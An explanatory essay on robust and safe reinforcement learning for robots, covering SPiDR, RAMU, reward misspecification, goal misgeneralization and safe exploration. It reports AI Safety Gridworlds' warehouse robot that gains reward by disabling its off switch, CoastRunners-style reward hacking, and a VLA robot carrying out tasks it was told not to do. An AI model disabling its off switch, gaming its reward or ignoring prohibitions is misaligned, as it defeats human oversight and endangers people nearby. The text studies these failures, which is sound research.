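A *robust constrained MDP* combines a safety constraint with an uncertainty set. If J(π, P) and C(π, P) are the return and cost of policy π in the world P, the problem is

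max over π of [ min over P of J(π, P) ], subject to [ max over P of C(π, P) ] ≤ d.

The policy must stay within the budget in every world in the set. Among such policies, the designer wants the one with the highest worst-case return. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) was among the first to apply this idea to simulated robots with deep reinforcement learning.

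The formula contains two separate worst cases, because the world that is worst for reward may be harmless for safety. Suppose the reward is the negative of the trip time, and the cost counts collisions. The cart tries to drive at 2.5 m/s, but a thick carpet holds it to 1.5 m/s:

| Floor | Time for 60 m | Stopping distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dry (friction 0.6) | 24 s | 0.53 m |
| Thick carpet (friction 0.6) | 40 s | 0.19 m |
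| Soapy (friction 0.1) | 24 s | 3.19 m |

The cart earns the least reward on the carpet, though it stops most easily there, and incurs the highest cost on the soapy floor. *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses a simpler formulation that selects one worst world, by either reward or cost, and evaluates both there. If the designer selects it by reward, the cart passes its safety test on the carpet and then hits people on the soapy floor.

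The problem is much harder to solve when reward and cost have separate worst cases. In an ordinary constrained MDP, a training algorithm can subtract the weighted cost from the reward at every step, which leaves an MDP with no constraint. This doesn't work in the robust version, because the worst-case reward comes from the carpet and the worst-case cost from the soapy floor, and no single environment produces both.

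One consequence is that strong duality can fail. Ma and colleagues proved this with an example that has only two states, two actions and one uncertain transition probability. In their example, the best penalized score differs from the best return within the safety limit, whatever the penalty weight. A method that relies on penalty weights may therefore miss the best safe policy, though the gap doesn't prove that such methods always fail.

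Training can also get stuck. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two possible worlds, one worst for the objective and the other worst for the constraint. Near one poor policy, any small change that helps in one world hurts equally in the other. The effects cancel, so training stays at that policy even though a very different one would score better.

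Their remedy was an algorithm that improves either the objective or the constraint at each step, never a weighted sum of the two. They originally claimed that it would always find a nearly optimal safe policy, but withdrew the claim in an erratum after finding an error in the proof. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) then showed that even without a safety constraint and with only two possible worlds, the standard training method can stay near a policy with a worst-case total cost of 0.505 when another policy achieves 0.1.

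They also proved that, with several safety constraints, deciding whether any policy satisfies them all in every world is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it quickly for every problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The result holds even for rectangular uncertainty sets, which make the robust problem without constraints tractable. This is a worst-case result, and a particular cart or robot may be much easier. But a robot maker cannot count on a fast general method that finds the best safe policy, or even one that reliably detects when none exists.

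### SPiDR

*SPiDR* (2025), short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", adds a safety margin to domain randomization rather than searching for the exact worst case. The aim is a policy that is trained only in simulation and satisfies its safety constraint the first time it runs on the real machine.

Ordinary domain randomization can be combined with a constraint by requiring the average cost across the simulated worlds to stay within the budget. This average can underestimate the real cost because it can hide the dangerous worlds, as it did with the soapy floors, and because the simulator can be wrong in every world.

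The paper illustrates the second problem with a machine that makes one choice and then stays permanently in one of two states. One state gives 1 reward and 1 cost at every step, and the other gives neither. With illustrative numbers, the first action has a 60% chance of leading to the costly state in every simulated world but a 70% chance in reality. For the second action, the chances are 50% in simulation and 60% in reality. If the budget allows a probability of at most 60%, training chooses the first action because it earns more reward, but that action breaks the constraint in reality. Changing how often each simulated world appears in training makes no difference, because they all contain the same error.

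#### The lemma

SPiDR starts from a bound on how far the real cost can exceed the simulated one:

C_real(π) ≤ C_sim(π) + [γL/(1 − γ)] × W(π).

C_sim is the average discounted cost over the simulated worlds. W is the average Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states, over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. L is the most that the expected future cost can change when the state changes by one unit.

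The reasoning is similar to that behind the simulation lemma. An error of W in the next state changes the later cost by at most L × W. The machine makes such an error at every step, and adding up the changes in cost with the discount factor γ gives a bound of γLW/(1 − γ). Under this bound, unlike the simulation lemma's, a speed error of 1 cm/s counts as small.

The bound still requires a very accurate simulator. Suppose the simulated cost is 0.02 collisions, the budget is 0.05, γ is 0.99, and a change of 1 m/s in speed changes the expected number of collisions by at most 1. The extra term is then 99W, so the bound guarantees safety only if the simulator predicts the cart's next speed to within about 0.0003 m/s on average.

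#### The penalty

If training adds the extra term to the cost at each step, a policy that meets the budget in simulation will also meet it in reality. The difficulty is that nobody can calculate this term without data from the real machine. SPiDR replaces it with the disagreement among simulated worlds:

penalized cost = c(s,a) + κv(s,a).

Here c(s,a) is the ordinary cost of taking action a in state s. To calculate v, the simulator starts several worlds from the same state, applies the same action, and adds up the variances of the components of the next state. The weight κ sets how cautious the policy should be.

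Suppose the cart is simulated on four floors, with friction coefficients of 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and brakes as hard as it can from 2.5 m/s. After a tenth of a second, its speed is 2.40, 2.11, 2.01 or 1.91 m/s, and the variance is 0.034. If it instead brakes gently, at 0.98 m/s², it slows to 2.40 m/s on all four floors and the variance is zero. The penalty therefore discourages hard braking. To avoid both the penalty and the collision, the cart must drive slowly enough to stop by braking gently. With 1 m of clearance, that means at most 1.40 m/s, the same limit as under the worst-case constraint.

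#### The algorithm

1. Engineers choose which physical properties to vary, as in ordinary domain randomization.
2. The computer draws many worlds in which to run the policy and, for each of them, a further group of comparison worlds.
3. At each step, the policy chooses an action, and the simulator calculates the next state in the main world and in every comparison world.
4. The algorithm measures how much the comparison worlds disagree, multiplies this by κ and adds it to the cost.
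5. The episode continues from the next state in the main world.
6. Any method for constrained MDPs, such as CRPO or a Lagrange multiplier, trains the policy to maximize return while keeping the average penalized cost within the budget.

Only steps 3 and 4 differ from ordinary constrained training with domain randomization. In three simulated tasks, eight comparison worlds were enough to keep the cost within the budget, and training took only slightly longer with up to 32. A policy for a real four-legged robot took about an hour to train on a single consumer graphics card.

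#### The theorem and its assumptions

The main theorem is that a policy that meets the budget with the penalized cost in simulation also meets it on the real machine. This follows because the penalized cost is at least as large as the right-hand side of the lemma, which is at least as large as the real cost.

Most of the difficulty is in meeting the theorem's assumptions. First, some policy must be able to meet the penalized budget, which may be impossible if the simulator's uncertainty is high. Second, the expected future cost must change gradually with the state. This is doubtful for a cart whose cost jumps from 0 to 1 on contact, since one centimetre can separate a safe stop from a collision. Impact energy is a more suitable cost because it falls smoothly to zero as contact becomes gentler.

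Third, the penalty must be at least as large as the true mismatch term. A second theorem gives conditions under which disagreement can stand in for the mismatch. With high probability,

largest mismatch ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n,

where n is the number of comparison worlds and the Cs are constants, apart from some slowly growing logarithms of n. The number ε limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the real world, and of each simulated world, from the average simulated world. The theorem also assumes that the possible states are bounded and that the simulated next states always differ by some minimum amount.

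Adding more simulated comparison worlds shrinks the last two terms of the gap, but no number of them can reduce C₂ε. Engineers don't know ε or the constants, so they have to choose κ by judgement. The paper suggests starting with a large κ on the real robot and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the budget.

### Tests on two real robots

The first test used a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands of up to 0.45 m/s forwards while turning and stepping sideways. Excessive joint movement can make its legs hit each other, causing falls or damage, so the cost was 1 for every control step in which any joint entered the outermost quarter of its range. The team trained each method five times and tested each policy ten times on the robot, using the same commands throughout.

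The second test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles (tyres, according to the *SPiDR* project page). Each collision was scored by the car's kinetic energy, so a hard crash counted for more than a light touch. Training was again run five times, and each policy was tested five times.

SPiDR kept both robots within their cost budgets. Ordinary domain randomization met the budgets in simulation but greatly exceeded them on both real robots. The Go1 followed its commands about as well with either method. The race car did better with SPiDR because the more cautious policies were slower and didn't overshoot the goal. The Go1 result also held with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm.

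A simpler remedy is to train with a smaller budget. The team tried a budget of zero on the race car, but the car still broke the constraint in the real world, partly because training never found a policy that met that budget in simulation. A smaller budget also adds the same caution everywhere, whereas SPiDR's penalty applies only where outcomes differ between the simulated worlds.

These results are good evidence that SPiDR can prevent violations that ordinary domain randomization does not prevent, but weaker evidence that engineers can choose the right amount of caution before a machine's first run. The team tried several values of κ on the real robots, and 45 was the one that let the race car reach its goal within the budget. If the first κ is large enough, the early runs are safe and the later ones only improve performance, but engineers need prior knowledge of the simulator's accuracy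 to choose such a value. Mistakes in these tests meant a bent joint or a toy car hitting a tyre, which are more acceptable than a cart hitting a patient.

The guarantee also covers only the average cost, so even with a perfect simulator, a cart that hits someone on every soapy floor can be within its budget. A hospital that wants protection on each floor has to add a separate constraint for soapy floors or set a much smaller budget.

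### When reality lies outside the simulated range

Suppose a cart trained with SPiDR drives at 1.40 m/s and brakes gently enough that it moves the same way on all four simulated floors, so the penalty is zero. If the real floor is unlike all four and has a friction coefficient of 0.05, the cart needs 2.0 m to stop and hits a person 1 m ahead at about 1 m/s.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the floor violates its assumptions. Without sensor or motor noise, the simulated worlds give the real outcome a probability of zero, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite. The zero variance also violates the assumption of a minimum difference between predictions. But a maker who has never measured such a floor cannot tell from the simulations that either assumption has failed. In the paper's two-action example, all the simulated worlds are identical, so comparing them can't reveal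 the error they share.

In experiments, SPiDR often worked outside its training range anyway. The team tested it on six simulated tasks, most of which changed a property that had been fixed in training. For example, a four-legged robot trained with one value of floor friction and then ran on floors with friction up to 0.95 lower on the simulator's scale. The simulated race car trained with a simple model that ignored forces between the tyres and the ground, but the test included them. SPiDR met the constraint in all six tasks, while ordinary domain randomization failed in all six.

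A likely reason is that unstable situations amplify errors of every kind. In a task where a cart had to balance a pole, outcomes differed most between the simulated worlds when the pole was nearly upright, where a small push in either direction leads to a very different result. A policy that avoids such states is also protected against some errors that nobody simulated. Avoiding them helps less when a robot brakes gently on a floor that is more slippery than expected, because nothing looks unstable until the wheels slip.

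Simulating a wider range of worlds isn't always enough to keep a policy safe. It would work for the cart if somebody thought to include friction of 0.05. But when the team widened the range of the race car's throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, policies trained with ordinary domain randomization still broke the constraint. None of the simulated worlds included the tyre forces, however widely the throttle varied.

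The theorem is therefore most useful for identifying what engineers need to measure. If they have good evidence that the real floors are within the simulated range, the theorem gives a limit on average cost, but they have to get that evidence elsewhere.

### RAMU

An earlier method, RAMU, needs only one training environment. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, designed it for machines that are hard to simulate, where engineers may have to collect data on real hardware. It works as follows:

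1. The machine takes an action, and the algorithm records how the state changed.
2. The algorithm invents five alternative next states by making each part of that change up to 20% larger or smaller at random.
3. It predicts the future reward and cost from each alternative, and sorts the predictions from worst to best.
4. It trains on a weighted average in which bad predictions count more. With the settings in the main experiments, the worst of the five gets 46% of the weight and the best 6%.

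If only one of the five alternatives leads to a collision, an ordinary average predicts 0.20 collisions and RAMU predicts 0.46. RAMU sorts rewards and costs separately, so the worst alternative for reward may not be the worst for cost. Queeney and Benosman proved that this method is equivalent to planning for the least favourable reweighting of the invented worlds, within limits set by the weights.

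They tested RAMU on five simulated control tasks, in environments that differed from the training one:

| Training method | Policies that met the safety constraint in tests | Needed for training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary constrained training | 51% | One environment |
| RAMU | 80% | One environment |
| Domain randomization, varying the property that changed in tests | 76% | Adjustable simulator |
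| Domain randomization, varying a different property | 55% | Adjustable simulator |
| Adversarial training | 82% | An opponent that sometimes takes over the controls |

The two rows for domain randomization show that its results depend heavily on guessing the right property to vary. RAMU avoids this guess by scaling every change in state, but the worlds it invents may be unlike any real one. For example, making every change 20% larger or smaller does not reproduce the effect of a soapy floor, on which the cart loses five-sixths of its braking. Queeney and Benosman acknowledge that RAMU's safety depends on the choice of invented worlds and weights, and that RAMU limits only the expected total cost.

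In *SPiDR*'s comparison with RAMU, the two methods performed similarly on the standard simulated control tasks, but SPiDR did much better on the simulated race car. On the real Go1, RAMU followed the commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without falling. The comparison is somewhat unequal because RAMU used its default settings and a single simulated environment, while SPiDR trained in many. *SPiDR* suggests that RAMU might do better when combined with domain randomization, but does not test this.

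*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) presents a stricter method than RAMU. It plans for the worst possible next state within a set, whereas RAMU plans for the worst weighting of several possible next states. Its policies satisfied the safety constraint in 87% of test environments, compared with 80% for RAMU, but earned slightly less reward.

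## Where robustness and safety coincide and where they part

A simple argument says that the safety of a machine with a learned policy is just a robustness problem:

1. Training makes the policy's behaviour acceptable in the training conditions.
2. In use, the machine meets other conditions.
3. Nothing in training constrains its behaviour there.
4. So when the machine does harm, distribution shift is the cause.

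If making a policy more robust also makes the product safer, a maker that wants a safer product should train the policy in simulation to cope with more floors, loads and delays. Otherwise, some of that training will make the product better at its job without making it less dangerous.

### Testing the premises

The second premise is hard to deny. No simulator contains every floor in every hospital, and tyres wear.

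The third is too strong, because behaviour that training did not determine can still be harmless. A failing machine often just stops. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) reports 79 failures in 352 simulated runs of OpenVLA, an openly available vision-language-action model, with ordinary instructions. In all 79, the robot arm stalled without completing any task. A mechanical speed limiter also constrains a machine in conditions that its policy was never trained for.

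The argument depends mostly on its first premise, that training makes the policy acceptable in its training conditions. If it did, the policy would behave unacceptably only in other conditions, apart from bad luck. But training only makes the return high. The cart that meets somebody on one trip in 1,000 gets a higher return by driving at 3 m/s and hitting them, even on the same floors it trained on. A policy with a high return is acceptable only if the reward, together with any constraint, covers everything that matters, and the designer has to ensure that separately.

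### Four kinds of machine

Since robustness concerns the return and safety concerns harm, a machine can have either one without the other.

| | Return holds up under shift | Return collapses under shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Safe** | A cart at 1.08 m/s takes about 55 seconds on every floor with friction of at least 0.1, and always stops within 0.6 m | A cart stops whenever its camera image looks unfamiliar, so a shiny floor strands it and the parcels are late |
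| **Unsafe** | A cart rewarded only for speed takes 20 seconds on every floor, and hits anyone who steps out 0.6 m ahead | A humanoid loses its balance when its commands arrive late, and falls on somebody |

The robust but unsafe cart is an extreme case. Its only reward is −1 per second, so at a steady 3 m/s its return is −20 on every floor. No robustness test based on return could reveal a problem. Yet even with a friction coefficient of 0.6, the cart needs 0.76 m to stop.

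A fragile but safe cart scores poorly on most benchmarks. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) acknowledge this in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where their scoring combines safety with task completion. An agent that does nothing is safe in their test worlds, but it can score lower than one that reaches its goal unsafely.

Robustness and safety overlap much more for a machine that has to balance than for one that can stand still. Only a machine with a safe state, such as the cart, can be fragile but safe. The failure that ruins a walking humanoid's return is often a fall, which is also the hazard.

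### The drawer and the humanoid

Chen and colleagues measured performance and safety separately on two simulated robots, and the results fit this pattern. In the first task, a Franka robot arm had eight seconds to pull a drawer open by more than 30 cm. The simulator also kept a running score for straining the arm's joints towards their limits, and an episode counted as safe if the total stayed below 20.

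The experiment compared five methods, each trained three times with the same amount of experience: ordinary reinforcement learning, domain randomization, the adversarial method ATLA, and the safety methods RAMU and SPiDR. Every policy was then tested under 14 conditions, with 128 episodes per condition. Each condition moved one property outside the range used in domain randomization. In some, the cabinet was 40% lighter or heavier, though training had varied its mass by at most 20%. In others, commands arrived 50 or 67 milliseconds late, though the longest delay in training was 33 milliseconds.

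| Method | Episodes that opened the drawer | Episodes within the joint budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain randomization | 99.6% | 0% |
| SPiDR | 99.6% | 84% |

The policy trained with domain randomization is about as robust as a policy can be when robustness is measured by return. It opened the drawer almost every time under conditions that were not in its training, but it overstrained the arm every time.

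However, the 0% isn't evidence that shift made the arm unsafe. The domain randomization policy was trained without any joint cost, so nothing discouraged it from straining the joints, and it probably overstrained them in its training conditions too. SPiDR adds both a cost budget and a penalty where simulated worlds give different results, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Testing domain randomization with an ordinary cost budget would have helped to separate their effects. SPiDR's remaining 16% are less surprising because its budget limits the average cost, which allows some episodes to exceed it.

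In the second task, policies had to make a Unitree G1 humanoid walk. Each policy's performance score was its return under five conditions outside the training range, including a floor with friction of 0.1, body parts 50% heavier and commands 80 milliseconds late. Its safety score was the share of 20-second episodes it survived when commands came 20 to 80 milliseconds late. The two policies with the highest performance scores survived only about a quarter of those episodes. SPiDR had the highest survival rate.

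Unlike the arm's strained joints, the humanoid's falls are robustness failures. The policies broke down under a shift, and a robot that falls early also earns less reward. But the performance score averages five conditions, only one of which is a delay, so good walking in the other four can hide the falls. A maker could find the humanoid's weakness by checking the return under each shift separately, but the strain on the arm's joints would not show up in the return at all.

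### When the reward is wrong

Leike and colleagues' distinction between *robustness problems* and *specification problems* sorts these cases. Each of their test worlds, a small grid like a chessboard, has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden *performance function* that measures what the designers want. A failure is a robustness problem if the two are the same and a specification problem if they differ.

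"AI Safety Gridworlds" illustrates a robustness problem with a grid that has a lake of lava and a bridge across it. The agent trains with the bridge in one place, and in the test the bridge has moved by one square. The reward correctly penalizes falling in, but the agent has learned only one route.

In one of the specification problems, a robot crosses a warehouse through a narrow passage, where people often have to use its off switch to keep it from colliding with workers. The designers model this as a 50% chance that the robot gets stuck in the passage until the episode ends. A button elsewhere disables the off switch, but reaching it requires a detour. The robot receives 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. If the direct route takes 10 steps, for example, and the detour 16, the direct route returns 40 half the time and −100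 the other half, which averages −30. The detour returns 34, so the robot earns more reward on average by disabling its off switch first.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms on these worlds. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well. In the specification problems they did poorly on the hidden measure, but they had received no information about it.

Training in a wider range of conditions doesn't fix a reward that omits a harm. Suppose a drip stand blocks half the corridor. The cart can go round it in three seconds or push it aside in one, and the reward penalizes touching a person but not a drip stand. Pushing then earns two more points on a dry floor, on a wet one and with worn tyres. If one policy has a higher return than another in every world in the uncertainty set, it also has the higher average and the higher worst case. Domain randomization and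 planning for the worst world therefore both produce a policy that pushes the stand, whether or not the drip is attached to a patient.

The best-known cases of reward hacking come from simulation. In the video game CoastRunners, the reward for a boat race had a loophole. In Leike and colleagues' small version, the boat earns points for crossing arrows on the track, and can earn just as many by going back and forth over one arrow as by racing. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses examples closer to physical products. One is a traffic controller rewarded for the speed of cars when the aim is short commutes. The two differ if some cars have to wait so that others can go fast.

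ANYmal's walking reward is a milder case. A fall reduced the return less than bad walking did, so the reward was a poor measure of danger, though it may have been good for teaching a robot to walk.

Whether an accident counts as a specification or a robustness problem depends on what the designer put in the reward. The damage to the arm would have been a robustness problem if the reward had penalized joint strain and the arm had still strained its joints when the cabinet was heavier. The distinction is easier to apply in a test world than in a hospital, where nobody has written down the performance function.

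### Is a wrong reward just another shift?

A defender of the original argument could reply that a wrong reward is also a shift, because the policy trains under one objective and people judge it by another. The designer should therefore include possible objectives in the uncertainty set and train the policy for the worst objective in that set.

Liu and colleagues worked this out in detail. They assume that the designer has a *reference policy* whose behaviour is tolerable, such as a record of how porters push carts. They call the reward used in training the proxy. Over the situations that the reference policy visits, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r. The true reward could be any function with that correlation, so the problem is

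max over π of [ min over R of J(π, R) ],

where R ranges over all such rewards. This is the robust MDP again, except that the opponent chooses what people want and not how the world behaves.

For any policy that does only things the reference policy sometimes does, they proved that

improvement in true reward ≥ rA − √(1 − r²) × √(D − A²).

The improvement is relative to the reference policy. A is the policy's average proxy reward, on a scale where the reference policy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the improvement is in standard deviations of the true reward. D is the *chi-squared divergence*, which measures how differently the two policies behave:

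D = Σ (new frequency − old frequency)² / old frequency,

summed over all combinations of state and action. The first term of the bound rewards a high proxy score. The second penalizes unusual behaviour, and does so more heavily the less the designer trusts the proxy.

Here is the bound for the cart and the drip stand, if the porters sometimes pass close to the stand and very occasionally push it, and the designer assumes r = 0.8:

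| What the cart always does | Time | How often porters do it | A | D | Guaranteed improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goes wide | 3 s | 90% | −0.32 | 0.11 | −0.31 |
| Passes close | 2 s | 9% | 2.59 | 10.1 | 0.97 |
| Pushes the stand | 1 s | 1% | 5.50 | 99 | −0.57 |

Ordinary training leads the cart to push, which is the fastest option. The robust method leads it to pass close instead, because porters push so rarely that the high score for pushing is weak evidence that it is a good idea. The method does not need any information about drips to produce this result.

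The result depends on the assumed correlation, r, though. If the designer assumes a correlation of 0.95, the guarantee rises to 2.6 for pushing the stand and to 1.9 for passing close to it, so the cart pushes. The true correlation may be far from either assumed value. If pushing the stand harms the patient as much as a delay of 1,000 seconds, the correlation over the porters' behaviour is about −0.55. The designer can't calculate that correlation without already knowing about the harm.

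Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose r yet. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for a simulated blood-glucose controller. In their experiments, the method had better worst-case returns than the earlier method it builds on, which also penalizes departures from a reference policy but relies on a single proxy. This is progress, although none of the tasks involved a robot.

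A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and headway, and looks for the worst weights. It did best when that assumption held, and lost much of its advantage when the true reward included features that the training reward left out. These omitted features are the main worry for physical safety, because a designer who thinks of an obstacle such as a drip stand can penalize touching it.

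*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a much wider class of objectives and shows that a safety constraint is a special case. The opponent then chooses the Lagrange multiplier, which is the weight of the penalty for a collision. This neatly unifies the two subjects, but somebody still has to define a collision and decide how much collision risk is allowed.

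The reply is mathematically valid, but it saves the argument by changing what "robustness" means. Manufacturers usually make a product more robust by learning about floors, motors and delays. To make it robust to a wrong reward, they have to learn what patients and nurses would object to, and a simulator doesn't include that information unless somebody adds it.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

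A policy can also learn to pursue the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, during training, but they placed it randomly during testing.

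The trained agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles. But it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, as if its goal had been to go right. It picked up the coin somewhat more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so it hadn't ignored the coin completely.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, and contrast it with a *capability failure*, in which the agent does nothing sensible. Their formal test compares how probable the agent's path τ is under two explanations. The probability is p_agent(τ) if an agent pursuing some reward produced the path, and p_device(τ) if an arbitrary mechanism did. A failure is goal misgeneralization if the return is low and p_agent(τ) is larger than p_device(τ) on average. They could calculate both probabilities only in a small grid world. For a robot, an engineer would have to guess a goal that fits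 the behaviour and test that guess.

If robustness means high return under distribution shift, goal misgeneralization is a robustness failure. It may be more dangerous than other robustness failures, because an agent that keeps its skills can do more harm pursuing the wrong goal than an incompetent agent can do by accident. Making the policy more capable can also make the problem worse. If a cart has learned to go to the wrong room, training it to handle soapy floors will make it reach that room more reliably.

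The other difference is in what kind of training helps. CoinRun's levels had a new layout every time, but this had no effect because the coin's position never varied. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of the training levels, the agents did much better. A later paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), repeated the experiment with the same outcome. In its variation, agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find it anywhere. Varying friction would not have helped, however long the training, because the coin would have stayed in the same place. So wider training fixes the problem if it varies the right thing, but it is difficult to know what that is.

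In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that finds the right variation automatically. They reasoned that situations which reveal the wrong goal may be too rare in training to affect what the system learns. Suppose the cart earns a reward of 100 for handing a parcel to its recipient, who waits at the ward's front desk on 99% of simulated trips. A cart that always drives to the desk averages 99, and training may well stop there. In a hospital where recipients are elsewhere half the time, the same cart averages 50 and leaves medicine unattended on half its trips.

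Planning for the worst world doesn't necessarily fix this. If the uncertainty set includes a trip on which the recipient has gone home, every policy earns 0 on that trip, so the worst case is 0 whatever the cart does. Optimizing for the worst case then doesn't favor policies that look for anybody. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that this can happen.

They use *regret* instead, which is the best return possible in a situation minus the return the policy gets:

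regret(π, world) = max over π′ of J(π′, world) − J(π, world).

Regret is 0 when the recipient has gone home, because no policy could have done better, and 100 when the recipient is down the hall but the cart goes to the desk. An opponent that picks situations with high regret will therefore keep placing the recipient down the hall until the cart learns to look. The theorem is that any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also has a return within ε of the best under any mix of situations in the set, at least if the policy can see which situation it is in.

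In three maze games, agents trained with domain randomization learned the wrong goal unless revealing levels made up at least about 10% of training in two of the games, or 1% in the third. Training on high-regret levels usually required far fewer revealing levels. The strongest version of this method worked with as few as one in 100,000, but it calculated the best possible return exactly, which is feasible in a small maze but not in a setting like a hospital. One version that estimated regret from experience did worse than domain randomization in the most complicated game. The method also works only if the revealing levels have the right reward and there is some way for them to arise in training.

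### Robots that do what they were told not to

Srivastava and Aqlan found something similar in simulated robots controlled by vision-language-action models. They tested OpenVLA in a scene where it had learned ten tasks, including putting a bowl on a stove. The scene is the same for all ten, so only the instruction identifies the task. They gave the model prohibitions, such as "do not put the bowl on the stove".

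When told not to do a task, the robot did it anyway in 95 of 120 runs (79%) and stalled in the other 25. With ordinary instructions, it completed the task 78% of the time. On matched starting positions, it did the task in 81 of 92 runs when told to and in 76 of 92 when told not to, a difference that chance could explain. A simple classifier could detect the word "not" in the network's early layers without error, so the word reached the network but didn't change what the robot did.

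Srivastava and Aqlan call this an embodied case of goal misgeneralization. The label fits fairly well because the robot competently does the wrong thing, but OpenVLA learned from demonstrations and had no reward to misgeneralize from. None of the ten instructions it trained on contained a negation, so one could also say it never learned what "not" means for a robot. The distinction matters little to an operator who has just told a robot to keep away from the stove. The result comes from one model in one scene, and a model trained on prohibitions might obey them.

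A likely cause is that the model often did not need the instruction during training. *APT* (2026) describes how a robot model can learn to rely on the camera image and ignore the meaning of the words. If a certain arrangement of objects nearly always goes with a certain task, the model can identify the task from the image alone.

Capability failures are common in these models too. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) tested several on 50 simulated tasks and found that in unfamiliar conditions they often seemed to have the right goal but carried out the movement badly. More varied practice should help a robot that reaches for the right cup and misses it, but by itself does nothing for one that successfully picks up the wrong cup.

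When Srivastava and Aqlan changed the instruction halfway through a run, OpenVLA followed the new instruction in 99 of 285 runs, stalled in 163 and completed a wrong task in 23. Most of the failures in this scene were harmless stalls, but a nurse could not rely on being able to redirect a robot that fails to follow a correction about two times in three.

### Hazards that nobody listed

All the methods so far need someone to specify each danger as a cost, a penalty or a range of friction, but no one could list every danger in a hospital. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on one of its robot models, uses the term *semantic safety* for the common-sense constraints of working around people, for example that a box may be too heavy to lift or that spilled liquid is a slip hazard.

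Training a policy only to deliver parcels does little to make it detect such things. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the effects of actions, points out that two situations can match in everything needed to predict reward but differ in something that determines which action is safe. For example, a corridor may contain a drip stand on its own or one attached to a person. A network that learns only what it needs for the reward can lose this difference without making its predictions any less accurate for the task.

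Large models trained on text and images may do better, because their training data includes information about drips. The ASIMOV benchmark tests this with questions based on injuries that hospitals recorded. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the desired answers about 90% of the time on these questions, where random answers scored 49%. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 83.6% across the whole benchmark. Both models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of what current models can do, but they show that a model can recognize many hazards that no robot engineer listed for it.

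Answering a question about a written scene is much easier than noticing the danger while moving. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced a second version, ASIMOV-2.0, which adds videos of developing accidents and images that test whether a model respects a particular robot's physical limits. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, the models understood danger better in text than in video or action, and none reasoned adequately about the limits of a specific robot body. Small models that run on the robot also scored lower than large ones in the cloud. A cart may have to rely on the small models, because it must react to a spill within a fraction of a second and can't always wait for a data centre.

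A robot model may also recognize a hazard and still not avoid it. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) describes HazardArena, a benchmark that gives robot models pairs of tasks that need the same movement, one harmless and one dangerous because of what the object is used for. The models carried out both. Training on movements may have failed to connect the network's knowledge of hazards to its control of the arm, or it may have erased that knowledge. Either way, a good score on questions about injuries doesn't show that the robot will avoid causing one.

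## Learning on the real machine

A robot that kept learning in a real hospital could in principle discover hazards that nobody included in the simulator. *Safe exploration* means trying new actions to learn from them without causing unacceptable harm. This is difficult because the most direct way to learn that an action is harmful is to take it.

Suppose the cart drives at 3 m/s, and somebody steps out 0.6 m ahead on one trip in 1,000. If the cart learns only from the outcomes of its own trips, the first sign that this speed is dangerous is a collision, which happens after 1,000 trips on average. Until then, every trip is evidence that this speed is safe. To avoid that collision, the cart needs knowledge that it didn't get by trial, such as a physical model of braking or a manoeuvre that engineers already trust.

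### Being able to get back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, proposed that an exploring machine should always be able to return to where it started. Most earlier exploration methods assumed that the environment is *ergodic*, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Physical machines break this assumption because some mistakes, such as crashing a helicopter, can't be undone. People explore more carefully than these methods do. For example, a novice pilot keeps a model helicopter low enough to land safely if the engine stops, and a skier avoids a valley that has no lift back up.

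The condition involves two policies. An outbound policy explores, and at a random moment T somebody recalls the machine and a return policy takes over. The outbound policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy for which

average over possible worlds of [ probability of getting from S_T back to s₀ ] ≥ δ.

Here s₀ is the starting state and S_T is the state at the moment of recall. The average weights each world by how likely the agent considers it.

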